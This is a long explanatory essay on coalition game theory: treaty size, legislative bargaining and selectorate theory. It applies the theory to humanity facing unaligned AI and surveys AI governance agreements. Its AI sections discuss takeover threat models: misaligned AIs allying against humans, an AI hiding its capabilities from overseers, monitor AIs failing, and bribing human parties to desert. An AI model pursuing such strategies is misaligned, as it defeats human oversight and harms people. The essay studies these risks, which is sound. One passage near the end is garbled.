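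Suppose ten identical countries each decide how much effort to put into cutting pollution. Each unit of effort by any country gives all ten countries one unit of benefit each. A country's cost is half the square of its own effort, so an effort of 4 costs it 8.

A country acting alone stops at an effort of 1, because any further effort would cost it more than it gains. If all ten do this, each gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 0.5, for a net benefit of 9.5. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so a treaty with k members requires an effort of k from each. With all ten inside, each gets a benefit of 100 at a cost of 50, for a net benefit of 50. If one leaves, it cuts its effort to 1 and the other nine cut theirs to 9, so each country's benefit falls to 82. The country that left bears a cost of only 0.5, so its net benefit is 81.5.

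| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Barrett's 1995 report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, *The economics of international agreements*, gives the same example with payoffs 400 times as large.

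The limit of three follows from comparing what a country loses and saves by leaving a treaty of k members. Its own effort falls by k − 1, and each of the k − 1 remaining members reduces its effort by 1. The country therefore loses 2(k − 1) in benefit. Its cost falls from k²/2 to 1/2, a saving of (k − 1)(k + 1)/2. Leaving pays when

(k + 1)/2 > 2, or k > 3.

A country gains by leaving a treaty only if the treaty has more than three members. This is true however many countries there are, so even with a hundred countries the treaty would stop at three members. Three members out of ten countries achieve about 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, but three out of a hundred achieve only about 0.1 per cent. The model doesn't determine which three countries sign, since each would rather be an outsider.

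Real treaties are much larger. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental treaty has 25 members, and more than three-quarters have more than five. Their size counts against the model only if members do much more than they would have done without a treaty. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) shows that larger treaties can be stable under other cost assumptions but may achieve very little. In one of its examples, a treaty of 23 out of 100 countries is stable, but each member makes far less than a billionth of the effort that a treaty of all 100 would require. A country joins a treaty that large only if its entry makes the other members work many times harder, so they must have been doing almost nothing before it joined.

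The limit also depends on the rules for forming coalitions. Heitzig points out that the small treaties come from models in which only one coalition can form and members can leave freely, whereas his own model lets agreements build on one another.

### When a fixed number must contribute

In the treaty model, each country's effort adds a little to the benefit. Other public goods need a certain number of contributors and are worth nothing with fewer. Suppose six of the ten countries must contribute to a shared defence, which is worth 20 to every country and costs each contributor 5. With exactly six members, each member gets 15 and each outsider gets 20. If one member left, the defence would fail and that member would get nothing, so all six stay.

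A seventh member could leave and get 20 instead of 15. The treaty therefore shrinks to the smallest number of members that can achieve its purpose, as Riker predicted. But here the surplus member leaves to avoid the cost, and the others have no reason to expel it. If they were splitting a fixed total cost, they would want it to stay.

The six-member treaty may still fail to form. A country that expects nobody else to sign gains nothing by signing, so a treaty with no members is also stable. Even if all ten countries want the defence, each would like to be one of the four that don't pay for it. These problems are smaller when all ten must sign to produce the benefit, because then nobody can free-ride and each country gains by signing if it expects the others to sign.

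Uncertainty about how many members are needed can keep surplus members in the coalition. If the seventh member is necessary with probability p, leaving saves it 5 but loses it 20p on average, so it stays if p is more than a quarter. Free-riding is therefore most tempting when each member is confident that the others are enough.

### Making countries join

A treaty can create its own threshold by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it. If the treaty in the ten-country model requires all ten to ratify, a country that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 50, so every country signs.

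This works only if the others would abandon the treaty when one country refuses. Nine countries that went ahead anyway would get 41.5 each instead of 9.5, and a country that expects this will refuse and get 81.5. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts two camps divided over the same question. One expects only small treaties, and the other thinks that a treaty including every country can last. The second camp's result, which Tulkens developed with Parkash Chander, assumes that all cooperation ends if any country leaves. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* objects that carrying out this threat would not be in the remaining countries' interest.

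A threshold below full membership also lets some countries stay out, and it can give the last necessary member a strong bargaining position. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Many observers believed the EU had given this support in exchange for ratification.

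Harstad describes a milder threat that countries would want to carry out. In his model, countries cut emissions and invest in green technology, but the treaty covers only emissions. If one country refuses to join, the others sign a treaty for a single period because they expect that country to join the next one. A short treaty discourages investment, since a country with more green technology will have to accept a lower emissions limit in the next negotiation. The country that refused therefore suffers from the others' lower investment as well as their higher emissions.

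This can make much larger treaties stable. For example, if δ is 0.9 and the cost of technology rises as steeply as the cost of cutting consumption, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members. Treaties of two or three members remain possible. The limit returns to three if the treaty's length is fixed in advance or if the treaty covers investment as well.

Members can also penalise outsiders. Suppose each member can impose a loss of p on every outsider without losing anything itself. A country that leaves a treaty of k members then loses an extra p(k − 1), and the largest stable treaty has 2p + 3 members. A p of 3.5 is enough to keep all ten countries in. Real penalties, such as trade bans, usually also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat less credible.

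The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. But the treaty's success is weak evidence that trade penalties alone work, because it also gained a fund to help poorer countries meet their costs, and industry found substitutes for many of the chemicals.

Payments to new members are another remedy. Carraro and Siniscalco found that a treaty's members can use their own gains to pay other countries to join, and can sometimes bring in everyone, but only if some countries commit themselves to stay. Suppose three countries in the ten-country model have made that commitment. A fourth would get 14 inside the treaty and 15.5 outside. If each of the three pays it slightly more than 0.5, it joins, and they end up with almost 13.5 each instead of 11.5. Without the commitment, any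 of the three could then leave and get 15.5.

Five committed countries could afford to pay the other five to join. Each recruit would need 81.5, which is what it could get as the only outsider. That would leave 18.5 for each committed country. The five committed countries would do better to stop at eight members, which would leave them 23.5 each. So a coalition that pays its recruits may still prefer not to include everyone, even though outsiders share fully in the benefit.

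*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) lists transfers and issue linkage as probably the most popular proposals for enlarging treaties. Issue linkage ties the treaty to something members can withhold from outsiders, such as the results of joint research. This gives countries a reason to join, but if members must divide the linked benefit, they again have a reason to exclude others.

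### When gains are partly private

Volden and Wiseman's *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (2007) adds a public good to Baron and Ferejohn's model. The proposer divides a budget between a project that benefits every member and private payments to individual members. The result depends on r, the value of a dollar of private money to the member who receives it divided by the value of a dollar of public spending to each member.

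- If r is below 1, the proposer spends everything on the public good, and everyone votes yes.
- If r is higher than the number of votes needed to win, she spends everything on private payments to a minimum winning coalition.
- Between these limits, she spends just enough on the public good to win support and keeps the rest for herself. Everyone votes yes, because public spending that satisfies one of the other members satisfies them all.

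The limits here include the correction in Volden and Wiseman's (2008) *Erratum to “Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods”*. The upper limit makes sense if one counts only the winning side. In a committee of five, a dollar of public spending benefits the proposer and the two partners she needs, while a private dollar benefits one person. Private payments are the better way to build a majority only if r, the value of a private dollar relative to a public one, is above 3. The coalition therefore jumps from three members to five once the public good is valuable enough, although the proposer still takes all the private money.

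The model also makes the strange prediction that, in the middle range, public spending rises as members value it less. A higher r makes being the next proposer more attractive, so the current proposer must offer more to keep members from voting no. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* notes that this prediction depends on members valuing each extra dollar equally.

In *Pork Versus Public Goods* (2011), Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli tested the model on 250 Ohio State University students in committees of five, with a δ of 0.8. The table shows proposals from the tenth game onwards, when the players had experience.

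| Value of private money compared with public (r) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who should receive private money | none | proposer | proposer | proposer | three |
| Proposals with that number of recipients | 82% | 40% | 57% | 41% | 73% |
| Public share of the budget, predicted | 100% | 48% | 58% | 68% | 0% |
| Public share of the budget, proposed | 96% | 93% | 86% | 57% | 11% |

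The students behaved much as predicted at the two extremes. In the middle range, public spending fell as r rose, contrary to the theory. The more a proposal gave the proposer, the more likely members were to reject it, so proposers couldn't take as much as the model allowed. At an r of 1.2, a proposer who took some private money and won the vote earned only 26 cents more on average than one who spent everything on the public good. Members rejected 14 per cent of the proposals that paid only the proposer, and none of those that spent everything on the public good.

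At an r of 2.7, the proposer should have won everyone's support with public spending, but 39 per cent of the late proposals gave private money to exactly three members. Over the whole experiment, proposals of this kind failed more often than those that gave private money only to the proposer, and when they passed, they earned the proposer about $2 less. Some proposers therefore built a minimum winning coalition even when including everyone would have paid them more.

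### Leaders and their supporters

Selectorate theory applies a similar calculation to governments. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) call the people with a say in choosing a leader the selectorate. To stay in power, the leader needs a winning coalition from within this group. The country's institutions determine the coalition's size, which may be half the voters in a democracy or a few generals in a dictatorship.

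In their example, a leader has $1,000, which can buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. The two options are equal at 50 supporters, who would get $20 each. Fifty is also Volden and Wiseman's upper limit here, because a private dollar is worth 50 times as much to its recipient as a dollar of public spending is to each person.

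The ten supporters have Riker's reason to keep others out, since an eleventh would cut each payment to about $91. The hundred supporters who receive a public good lose nothing if another person joins them. But the small group is easy to replace if the selectorate is large. A supporter who helps a challenger take power can't be sure of a place in the new leader's coalition. If the coalition has ten members and the selectorate has 1,000, the chance is 1 per cent. The leader can therefore keep her supporters loyal for less than $100 each and pocket the difference.

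In a laboratory experiment reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015), leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to make private payments to particular people.

Evidence from real governments is harder to interpret, because countries where leaders need many supporters also tend to be democratic in other ways. Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the theory's main statistical tests had not controlled for democracy properly. In a reply the same year, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method, ran new tests, and found that coalition size had the predicted and statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

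But better controls can't fix a poor measure of coalition size. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the theory's measures are flawed, and that its two groups are hard to identify in dictatorships where formal rules don't determine who takes power. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) has since introduced a measure built from different data. The groups are still hard to identify, though, and hardest in the regimes where private payments should matter most.

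## What the theory implies for people facing a unified AI

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which people control 99 per cent of all resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls the other 1 per cent. If the people divide into 99 equal groups, each group has as much as the AI. If each group can also gain influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred players should end up with equal influence over the future, which would give people 99 per cent of it.

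Christiano called the second condition the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much. The name comes from proofs about two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

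Christiano considered the assumption close enough to the truth to reason with, but he listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important was that people may not know how to build an AI that does what they want, in which case they can't copy the strategy of building a very capable one. Another was that an AI might threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, a threat that people who want to live in the world can't copy. He also noted that a large coalition needn't copy a small opponent's strategy if it can stop that opponent.

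### What a majority can secure

The mathematics comes from two theorems by the researcher Jessica Taylor. In her games, each player chooses an action, and the players' shares of a prize add up to 1. The games are symmetric, meaning a player's share depends on everyone's actions and not on who the player is.

Her first theorem shows that in some of these games a majority can take almost everything. Suppose each player picks one of 100 numbers, and those who pick the most popular number split the prize. A majority can choose a number at random and have all its members play it. Each outsider then has a 1 per cent chance of matching it, and the outsiders together can expect at most 1 per cent of the prize.

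Taylor's second theorem covers every symmetric game of this kind. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. To prove this, Taylor divides the coalition into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and has every group copy the opposition's method. By symmetry, all k groups, including the opposition, expect the same share, so the opposition can expect no more than 1/k. With 99 players against one, k is 100 and the coalition can secure at least 99 per cent of the prize.

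The first theorem requires the whole majority to act as one, since its members must agree on a number and keep it secret. Under the second, the groups choose independently, and people have to coordinate only within a group the size of the opposition. If the AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources, such a group would be roughly the size of the Dutch economy and would have to act with as much unity as the AI.

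Desertion also does less damage here than in an apex game, where the strong player needs only one partner. If one of the 99 players joins the AI, the other 98 can form 49 pairs and still secure 98 per cent. But if 40 of the hundred players are on the AI's side, the other 60 can be sure of only half.

Stuart Armstrong found a game in which a majority does no better than this, even if it acts as one and sees its opponents' moves first. Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and those who chose the less popular colour split the money. Two players team up, one picking red and the other blue. If the other three all pick blue, they lose 3 between them. Their best reply is to split two and one, which still loses them 0.5, because two of them can copy the opposing pair but the third has nobody to copy. Three-fifths of the players therefore get exactly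 half of the prize when the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

The three also have a reason to break up. If two of them choose different colours and share their gains and losses, they come out 0.5 ahead, while the third loses 1. The two gain by dropping him, as Riker would expect, although the opposing pair wins 0.5 either way.

Leftover players hardly matter when people outnumber the AI 99 to 1. The theorems' other assumptions matter more. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) objects that the first theorem describes a very specific kind of game and that the second requires knowing the other side's strategy. Taylor noted that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as a player's location, so it may be unclear what copying a strategy would mean. Because the shares always add up to 1, her games also leave out threats to destroy the prize.

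The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concluded that the assumption is more or less completely false. An unaligned AI could cause wars, pandemics or food shortages that would hurt people much more than people could hurt it by the same means. It could also carry out plans that people couldn't match, because they quarrel, follow laws and taboos, and lack clear goals. Safety precautions might also weaken any AI on their side. Taylor's second theorem partly addresses the problem of quarrels, since rival groups can each copy the AI without agreeing with one another. It doesn't address the other problems, and a country with divided institutions isn't a match for an AI of the same size.

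### Several AIs instead of one

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that several unaligned AIs with different goals would probably unite even if people tried to play them off against one another, because the AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. It compares people to a tribe that meets colonisers from two rival countries and offers to help one group trap the other. The colonisers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet each other far more often. Between meetings with the tribe, they use its offer as leverage with each other and reach a deal that the tribe could not have matched.

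The essay adds that AIs might be able to read each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals. Under the size principle, they would not want to include people in the agreement, because humanity would be a surplus member with whom they would have to share the gains.

The theory implies that AIs would exclude people only if the AIs can win without them. If one AI needs a partner to defeat another and partners share the gains according to strength, people may be the better choice because they would take a smaller share as the weaker partner, like the smallest party in Kalai's parliament. One reader of the essay replied that AIs with some concern for people would form a coalition around humanity, and that the remaining AIs would ally only out of necessity. Another objection is that a channel AIs use to build trust could also help their overseers, who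 might pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

The engineer Eric Drexler disputes the idea of a unified AI. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes AI as a pool of resources that people can organise into planners, critics and monitors, each with a limited task and some with opposing roles. These systems could collude only if they shared an improper goal, which he expects designers to be able to prevent. His argument is about what people could build, and it doesn't rule out somebody building a single agent with its own aims.

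Using AIs to watch other AIs can fail even if none of them conspire. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models a population in which AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned AIs leave people a share x of the resources they control, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so misaligned AIs spread whenever σq is less than x. If the monitors come from the same population, q falls as misaligned AIs become more common. Suppose x is 0.2, σ is 0.5, and q is 0.8 when every monitor is aligned. Misaligned AIs then take over if they start as more than half of the population and die out if they start as less.

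### How many people it takes

If the AI acts as a unit, the danger of desertion depends on how many human parties are needed to beat it. Suppose there are 100 equally strong parties, all in the coalition, and the AI will spend up to W to break it. As in Groseclose and Snyder's model, the AI makes its offers last, and each party takes the better deal. If any 60 parties are enough to win, the AI must buy 41 to leave only 59. Paying each party W/41 to stay is enough to deter it, at a total cost of about 2.4W. If winning takes all 100, the AI has to buy only one, so each party must get W, for a total of 100W.

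| Parties it takes to win | Parties the AI must buy | Price of each party's loyalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 0.02W | 2.4W |
| 75 | 26 | 0.04W | 3.8W |
| 90 | 11 | 0.09W | 9.1W |
| 99 | 2 | 0.5W | 50W |
| 100 | 1 | W | 100W |

Expelling surplus members would make loyalty more expensive. If 60 parties are enough and the coalition shrinks to exactly 60, the cost rises from 2.4W to 60W.

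The coalition may be unable to afford even the lower amount. Suppose the only reward for each of 100 parties is an equal share of a prize V, which the AI would pay up to V to get. When 60 parties are enough to win, the AI can offer 41 of them slightly more than V/100 each and keep almost 59 per cent of the prize. The core of a game like this is empty, so people can stay united only if something besides their shares holds them together. They may disbelieve the AI's offers, value the victory for its own sake, or be able to punish deserters.

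Nobody knows how large a coalition people would need to win, and the size depends on how they try to do it. If the AI could keep running in any one country, people might need every country to shut it down. If the AI depended on a scarce input such as advanced chips, the few parties that controlled the supply might be enough to stop it.

People may also misjudge how strong the AI is. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by hiding its abilities unless it is too likely to be caught. This result holds whether or not the AI is aligned, but it assumes that highly capable AIs aren't too common. People who don't realise they face an adversary won't form a coalition against it.

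### Whether the AI would keep a deal

A party that deserts to the AI has to consider what happens after the AI wins. In the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, nobody joined the strongest player because he would have expelled his partners afterwards. An AI that had defeated everyone else would be in the same position, and no court could enforce its promises.

Distrust of the AI protects a coalition less well if its members also doubt one another. Suppose winning takes all 100 parties, and each is 99 per cent likely to stay loyal, independently of the others. The chance that the other 99 all stay loyal is then only 37 per cent. A party that cares only about survival does better to desert if it thinks the AI is more than 37 per cent likely to spare it. If 90 parties are enough to win, a loyal party is almost certain to survive, but so is a single deserter, who can also keep anything the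 AI paid in advance. The others would then need some way to punish the deserter, as the weak players in Oliver's experiments did.

Mohseni analyses what an AI would give people if it didn't care about them. If it would produce 30 per cent less without people, it will give up at most 30 per cent of resources to keep their cooperation. People who need 20 per cent to be as well off as they were before AI could still get that much. Once the AI would lose only 10 per cent without people, trade alone can't give them 20. People's ability to do damage can make up the difference. If the AI would also lose 15 per cent of its potential output in a breakdown in relations, people could get up to 25 per cent.

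Both kinds of leverage shrink if AI comes to need people less and its output outgrows the harm they can do. Mohseni assumes this will happen but doesn't derive it. An AI that is growing stronger also has trouble making credible promises, since it can renegotiate once it has the advantage. People who foresee this may halt its development even when both sides would gain from continuing. A binding promise would avoid that loss, and people are most likely to get one while they can still halt the AI.

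A separate deal gives the deserter even less security. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they compete until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. They keep their leverage only if they control the supply together. A small group that alone controls something essential has more leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, such a group stays better off than it was before AI long after everyone else has lost out. The party best placed to make a deal with an AI may therefore be one that the other people can't do without.

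An AI might keep its word out of self-interest. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a dominant AI that depends on what people produce would rather tax them than take everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Suppose it could take either 100 this year and 10 in every later year, or 40 every year. Taking 40 every year is better for the AI if it values income received next year at more than two-thirds of the same income received now, and a long-lived AI is likely to be that patient. Rival AIs might compete to take less if people could move between them. But a unified AI has no rivals, and the argument fails once it no longer depends on human production.

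A party may also help an adversary without meaning to desert. A company that gives an AI control of its operations may see this only as a profitable investment and never weigh the AI's promises.

### Survival and the spoils

People's incentive to exclude others from a coalition against a unified AI depends largely on what the coalition would win. Survival is a public good, so nobody gains by excluding others from it. But a victory would probably also leave things to divide, such as the AI's computers and political control over what replaced it.

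Suppose 100 parties each value survival at 50 and would share spoils of 1,000 equally. If it takes 90 parties to win, expelling ten raises each remaining party's share from 10 to 11.1. This is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of defeat by less than 2 percentage points. If each party is 99 per cent reliable, as before, a coalition of exactly 90 holds together only 40 per cent of the time, so expulsion would be a serious mistake.

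The incentive to exclude is stronger if 60 parties are enough to win. A coalition of 65 is then almost certain to keep the 60 it needs, and each member gets 15.4 of the spoils instead of the 10 it would get in a coalition of all 100. The 35 outsiders would survive if the coalition won, but they would get no share of the spoils, so the AI could recruit them cheaply. The AI would also need to buy only six of the 65 members, so securing the loyalty of all 65 would cost about 10.8W, compared with 2.4W for a coalition of all 100. Exclusion makes sense only if the members don't expect the AI to make offers.

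These examples assume that defeat would be equally disastrous for everyone. In the thirty-party model, a large enough loss from defeat can make members want to include everyone. However, an AI might leave people alive but poorer, and some parties might expect to lose much less than others. The less catastrophic defeat looks, the more the contest resembles an ordinary fight over shares.

### Power with fewer supporters

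Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Since 2025, Tom Davidson and other researchers on AI-enabled coups have warned that AI could replace these people and so let a small group seize power. A leader might give orders to an obedient AI workforce, a developer might build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people might have sole access to the strongest models.

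In selectorate theory's terms, AI would shrink the winning coalition, and a leader who needed almost nobody could keep nearly all the money. Obedient AI would also remove the protection players had in the purge model, because an AI that only follows orders doesn't fear being expelled next or claim a share of the spoils.

Some members of an all-human coalition would then rather rule with the AI's help than share power with everyone else. Other people would be surplus to them in Riker's sense. Mohseni makes the related point that if AI remains a tool, the question of whether it cares about people becomes a question of whether the people who control it care about everyone else.

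The argument assumes that the AI is obedient. A group that used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and administration, and would have fewer people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the group would become its weaker partner, and the AI would no longer need the group. This risk would give leaders a reason to keep some human supporters, though leaders who trusted the AI too much would overlook it.

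### If there were plenty for everyone

Drexler argues that AI could make such fights over shares much less attractive. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asks how two parties would compare 50 and 90 per cent shares of a total that is about to grow. He measures value on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of a party's resources is worth the same amount.

The table shows this for two parties that each start with half. The last column gives the highest risk worth taking to get 90 per cent, if failure would leave a party with what it has now.

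| Growth in the total | Gain from getting half | Gain from getting 90 per cent | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

The larger share is worth an extra 0.59 in every row, so on this scale abundance doesn't reduce the incentive to be greedy, but it does give the parties more to lose by fighting. The same is true of excluding people from a coalition. If 100 members are about to share a thousandfold increase, 51 of them could nearly double their shares by dropping the rest, but this would be worthwhile only if the risk of losing the increase were at most 9 per cent. Drexler thinks the logarithmic scale understates his case, because most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

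He accepts that some motives would remain. People may care about their rank or want power over others, and no amount of growth can give everyone the highest rank. They may also want a larger share for safety, since a rival with nine times their resources could be dangerous. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that abundance doesn't solve this security problem. He proposes using AI to build defences that work even against a richer rival, and to let each side verify that the other isn't preparing an attack. This proposal relies on the separate assumption that such defences are possible.

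The argument also applies more readily to people than to an AI. If an AI's goal gives it an equal use for every extra unit of resources, 90 per cent of the total is worth 1.8 times as much to it as 50 per cent, however large the total is. It would accept up to a 44 per cent risk of getting nothing for the larger share. Drexler attributes such open-ended goals to how people design an AI, not to high capability. Mohseni agrees that AI goals may be limited, and that an AI that wants nothing people have could leave them alone. But growth only reduces the share of resources needed to provide for people, and an AI that neither needs nor cares about them still has no reason to give up even a small share.

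## Whether a threat from AI has brought people and governments together

No unified AI has yet confronted everyone, so nobody knows from experience whether people would unite against one. Researchers can observe how people treat each other after being reminded of a common enemy or of robots, and how governments respond to a danger when they disagree about its size.

### Common enemies

Two psychological theories lead to opposite predictions. According to the common ingroup identity model, members of rival groups treat one another better once they see themselves as one larger group, and an outsider's presence can make them see themselves that way. According to realistic group conflict theory, groups become more hostile when they compete for scarce resources, so a threat to jobs should divide them.

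Foreign enemies have not reliably united Americans. In a preregistered experiment, 1,670 Republicans and Democrats did an online learning task with a bot labelled as a member of the other party. Some participants first saw material presenting Iran and Russia as common enemies. This made no significant difference to Democrats, but Republicans, especially very conservative ones, became less likely to learn from their partner. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) reports that times of heightened threat narrowed the gap between the parties' approval of the president, but only briefly. Polarisation among politicians and how close an election was explained far more of the gap. These threats were familiar and fairly distant, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to an attack.

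### Robots as the outsiders

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, asked whether robots could be the outsider that makes people feel alike. They ran a survey and five experiments, with 3,022 people in total. Among the 181 people surveyed, those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced against other groups of people (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25).

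| People | How the researchers reminded some of them of robots | Effect on prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | An article about robots taking jobs, compared with one that called this a fad | Lower by about 0.2 standard deviations on three measures, one of them not quite significant |
| 599 | They rated a humanoid robot, as well as groups of people, for roles such as doctor or a child's spouse | Groups of people rated 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
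| 729 | They gave bonuses to a workforce that included robots | Gap between white and Black workers' bonuses fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 583 | They wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce | None |
| 607 | They read that robots may soon marry people, take jobs and run for office | Groups of people rated 5.2 points higher |

The average effect across the six studies was 0.26 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the robot group would be less prejudiced than a random person from the comparison group about 57 per cent of the time.

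Jackson and his co-authors attribute the effect to "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all other people. In the essay experiment, participants sorted twelve groups, such as immigrants and Christians, into either the same box as themselves or a separate one. Those who had written about robots put an average of one more group in their own box, even though they were no less prejudiced overall.

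Some of the designs could produce these results without any such feeling. An immigrant may seem a better son-in-law simply because the next candidate on the list is a robot. The last experiment avoided this problem, but the researchers hinted at the answer they expected by asking people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common.

In the team's own data from 37 countries, however, explicit prejudice had risen more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment had risen there. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people unite when they see robots as a rival group, but become divided when they see them as an economic change, as with self-checkout tills.

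Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, found the opposite effect in eight studies. One used articles modelled on those in the first experiment above. Each of the 400 participants named a person from inside or outside their own social group and said how willing they would be to help that person. Reading that robots would take jobs and threaten humans didn't affect participants' willingness to help insiders. Their willingness to help outsiders fell from 4.26 to 3.76, or about 0.29 standard deviations.

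The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because disliking a race or religion differs from refusing to help one particular outsider. The effects are also similarly small. In another experiment, 161 students wrote letters of encouragement to poor children. Those first asked to write about the threat from robots wrote roughly 40 per cent less, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Xu and her co-authors also found that people gave less to charity in European countries where fear of robots was greater. This is weak evidence, because giving in these countries closely follows national income.

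Neither team compared a threat to jobs with a threat to survival. Xu and colleagues came closest. Their experiment with 270 people measured worry about humanity's future separately from worry about one's own job. When they analysed the two together, only worry about humanity's future predicted less willingness to help. This counts against the hope that fear for humanity would unite people even though fear for their jobs had not. But all the threatened participants did the same writing task, so we can't tell from this experiment how people would respond to a threat of extinction alone.

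Contact with AI may work differently from fear of it. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, a set of four studies, links *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*

The two subjects are the use of AI and a sense of belonging to humankind. But people who use a helpful tool aren't facing an enemy.

### Shared worry about AI

Opinion polls show that rival groups can share a worry without agreeing on what to do. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* reports Pew Research Center polls in which Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life but divided over whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow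 existing political divisions.

Some politicians from different parties have taken the same position on AI. In Canada, Conservative, Bloc Québécois and independent members of parliament and several senators have endorsed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI that calls for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Endorsing a statement requires much less of a politician than enforcing a ban would.

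### What governments and companies have signed

The table lists some of the main international agreements on AI since 2023. The figures for Paris and the Council of Europe come from Longterm Wiki's *International Coordination Mechanisms*, and the number of founders in the last row comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

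| Agreement | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Mostly countries that Britain had not invited |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | China |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 61 nations, including China | The United States and Britain |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 17 signatories, of which three had ratified it by January 2026 | China |
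| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 founders, including Russia, Brazil and Cuba | The United States |

The three summit statements are not binding and gave their signatories no benefits to divide, so the signatories had no gains to protect by keeping others out. The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it committed its signatories to little more than further cooperation.

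The two countries that refused to sign in Paris gave different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about governance and didn't deal adequately with national security, so a belief that AI was safe was not its reason for refusing. China's reasons for not signing in Seoul are less clear.

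The Council of Europe convention is legally binding, but it is designed to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to stop a hostile AI. It needs five ratifications to take effect.

Many countries worry more about missing the gains from AI than about the threat from it. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, covered the risks of a widening technological gap. Advanced chips and computing power are mostly in the United States and China. This concentration leaves other countries out, though it owes much to markets and early investment as well as to deliberate exclusion.

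Companies have also joined selectively. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty and the burden of the rules. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most severe risks.

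### Talks between the United States and China

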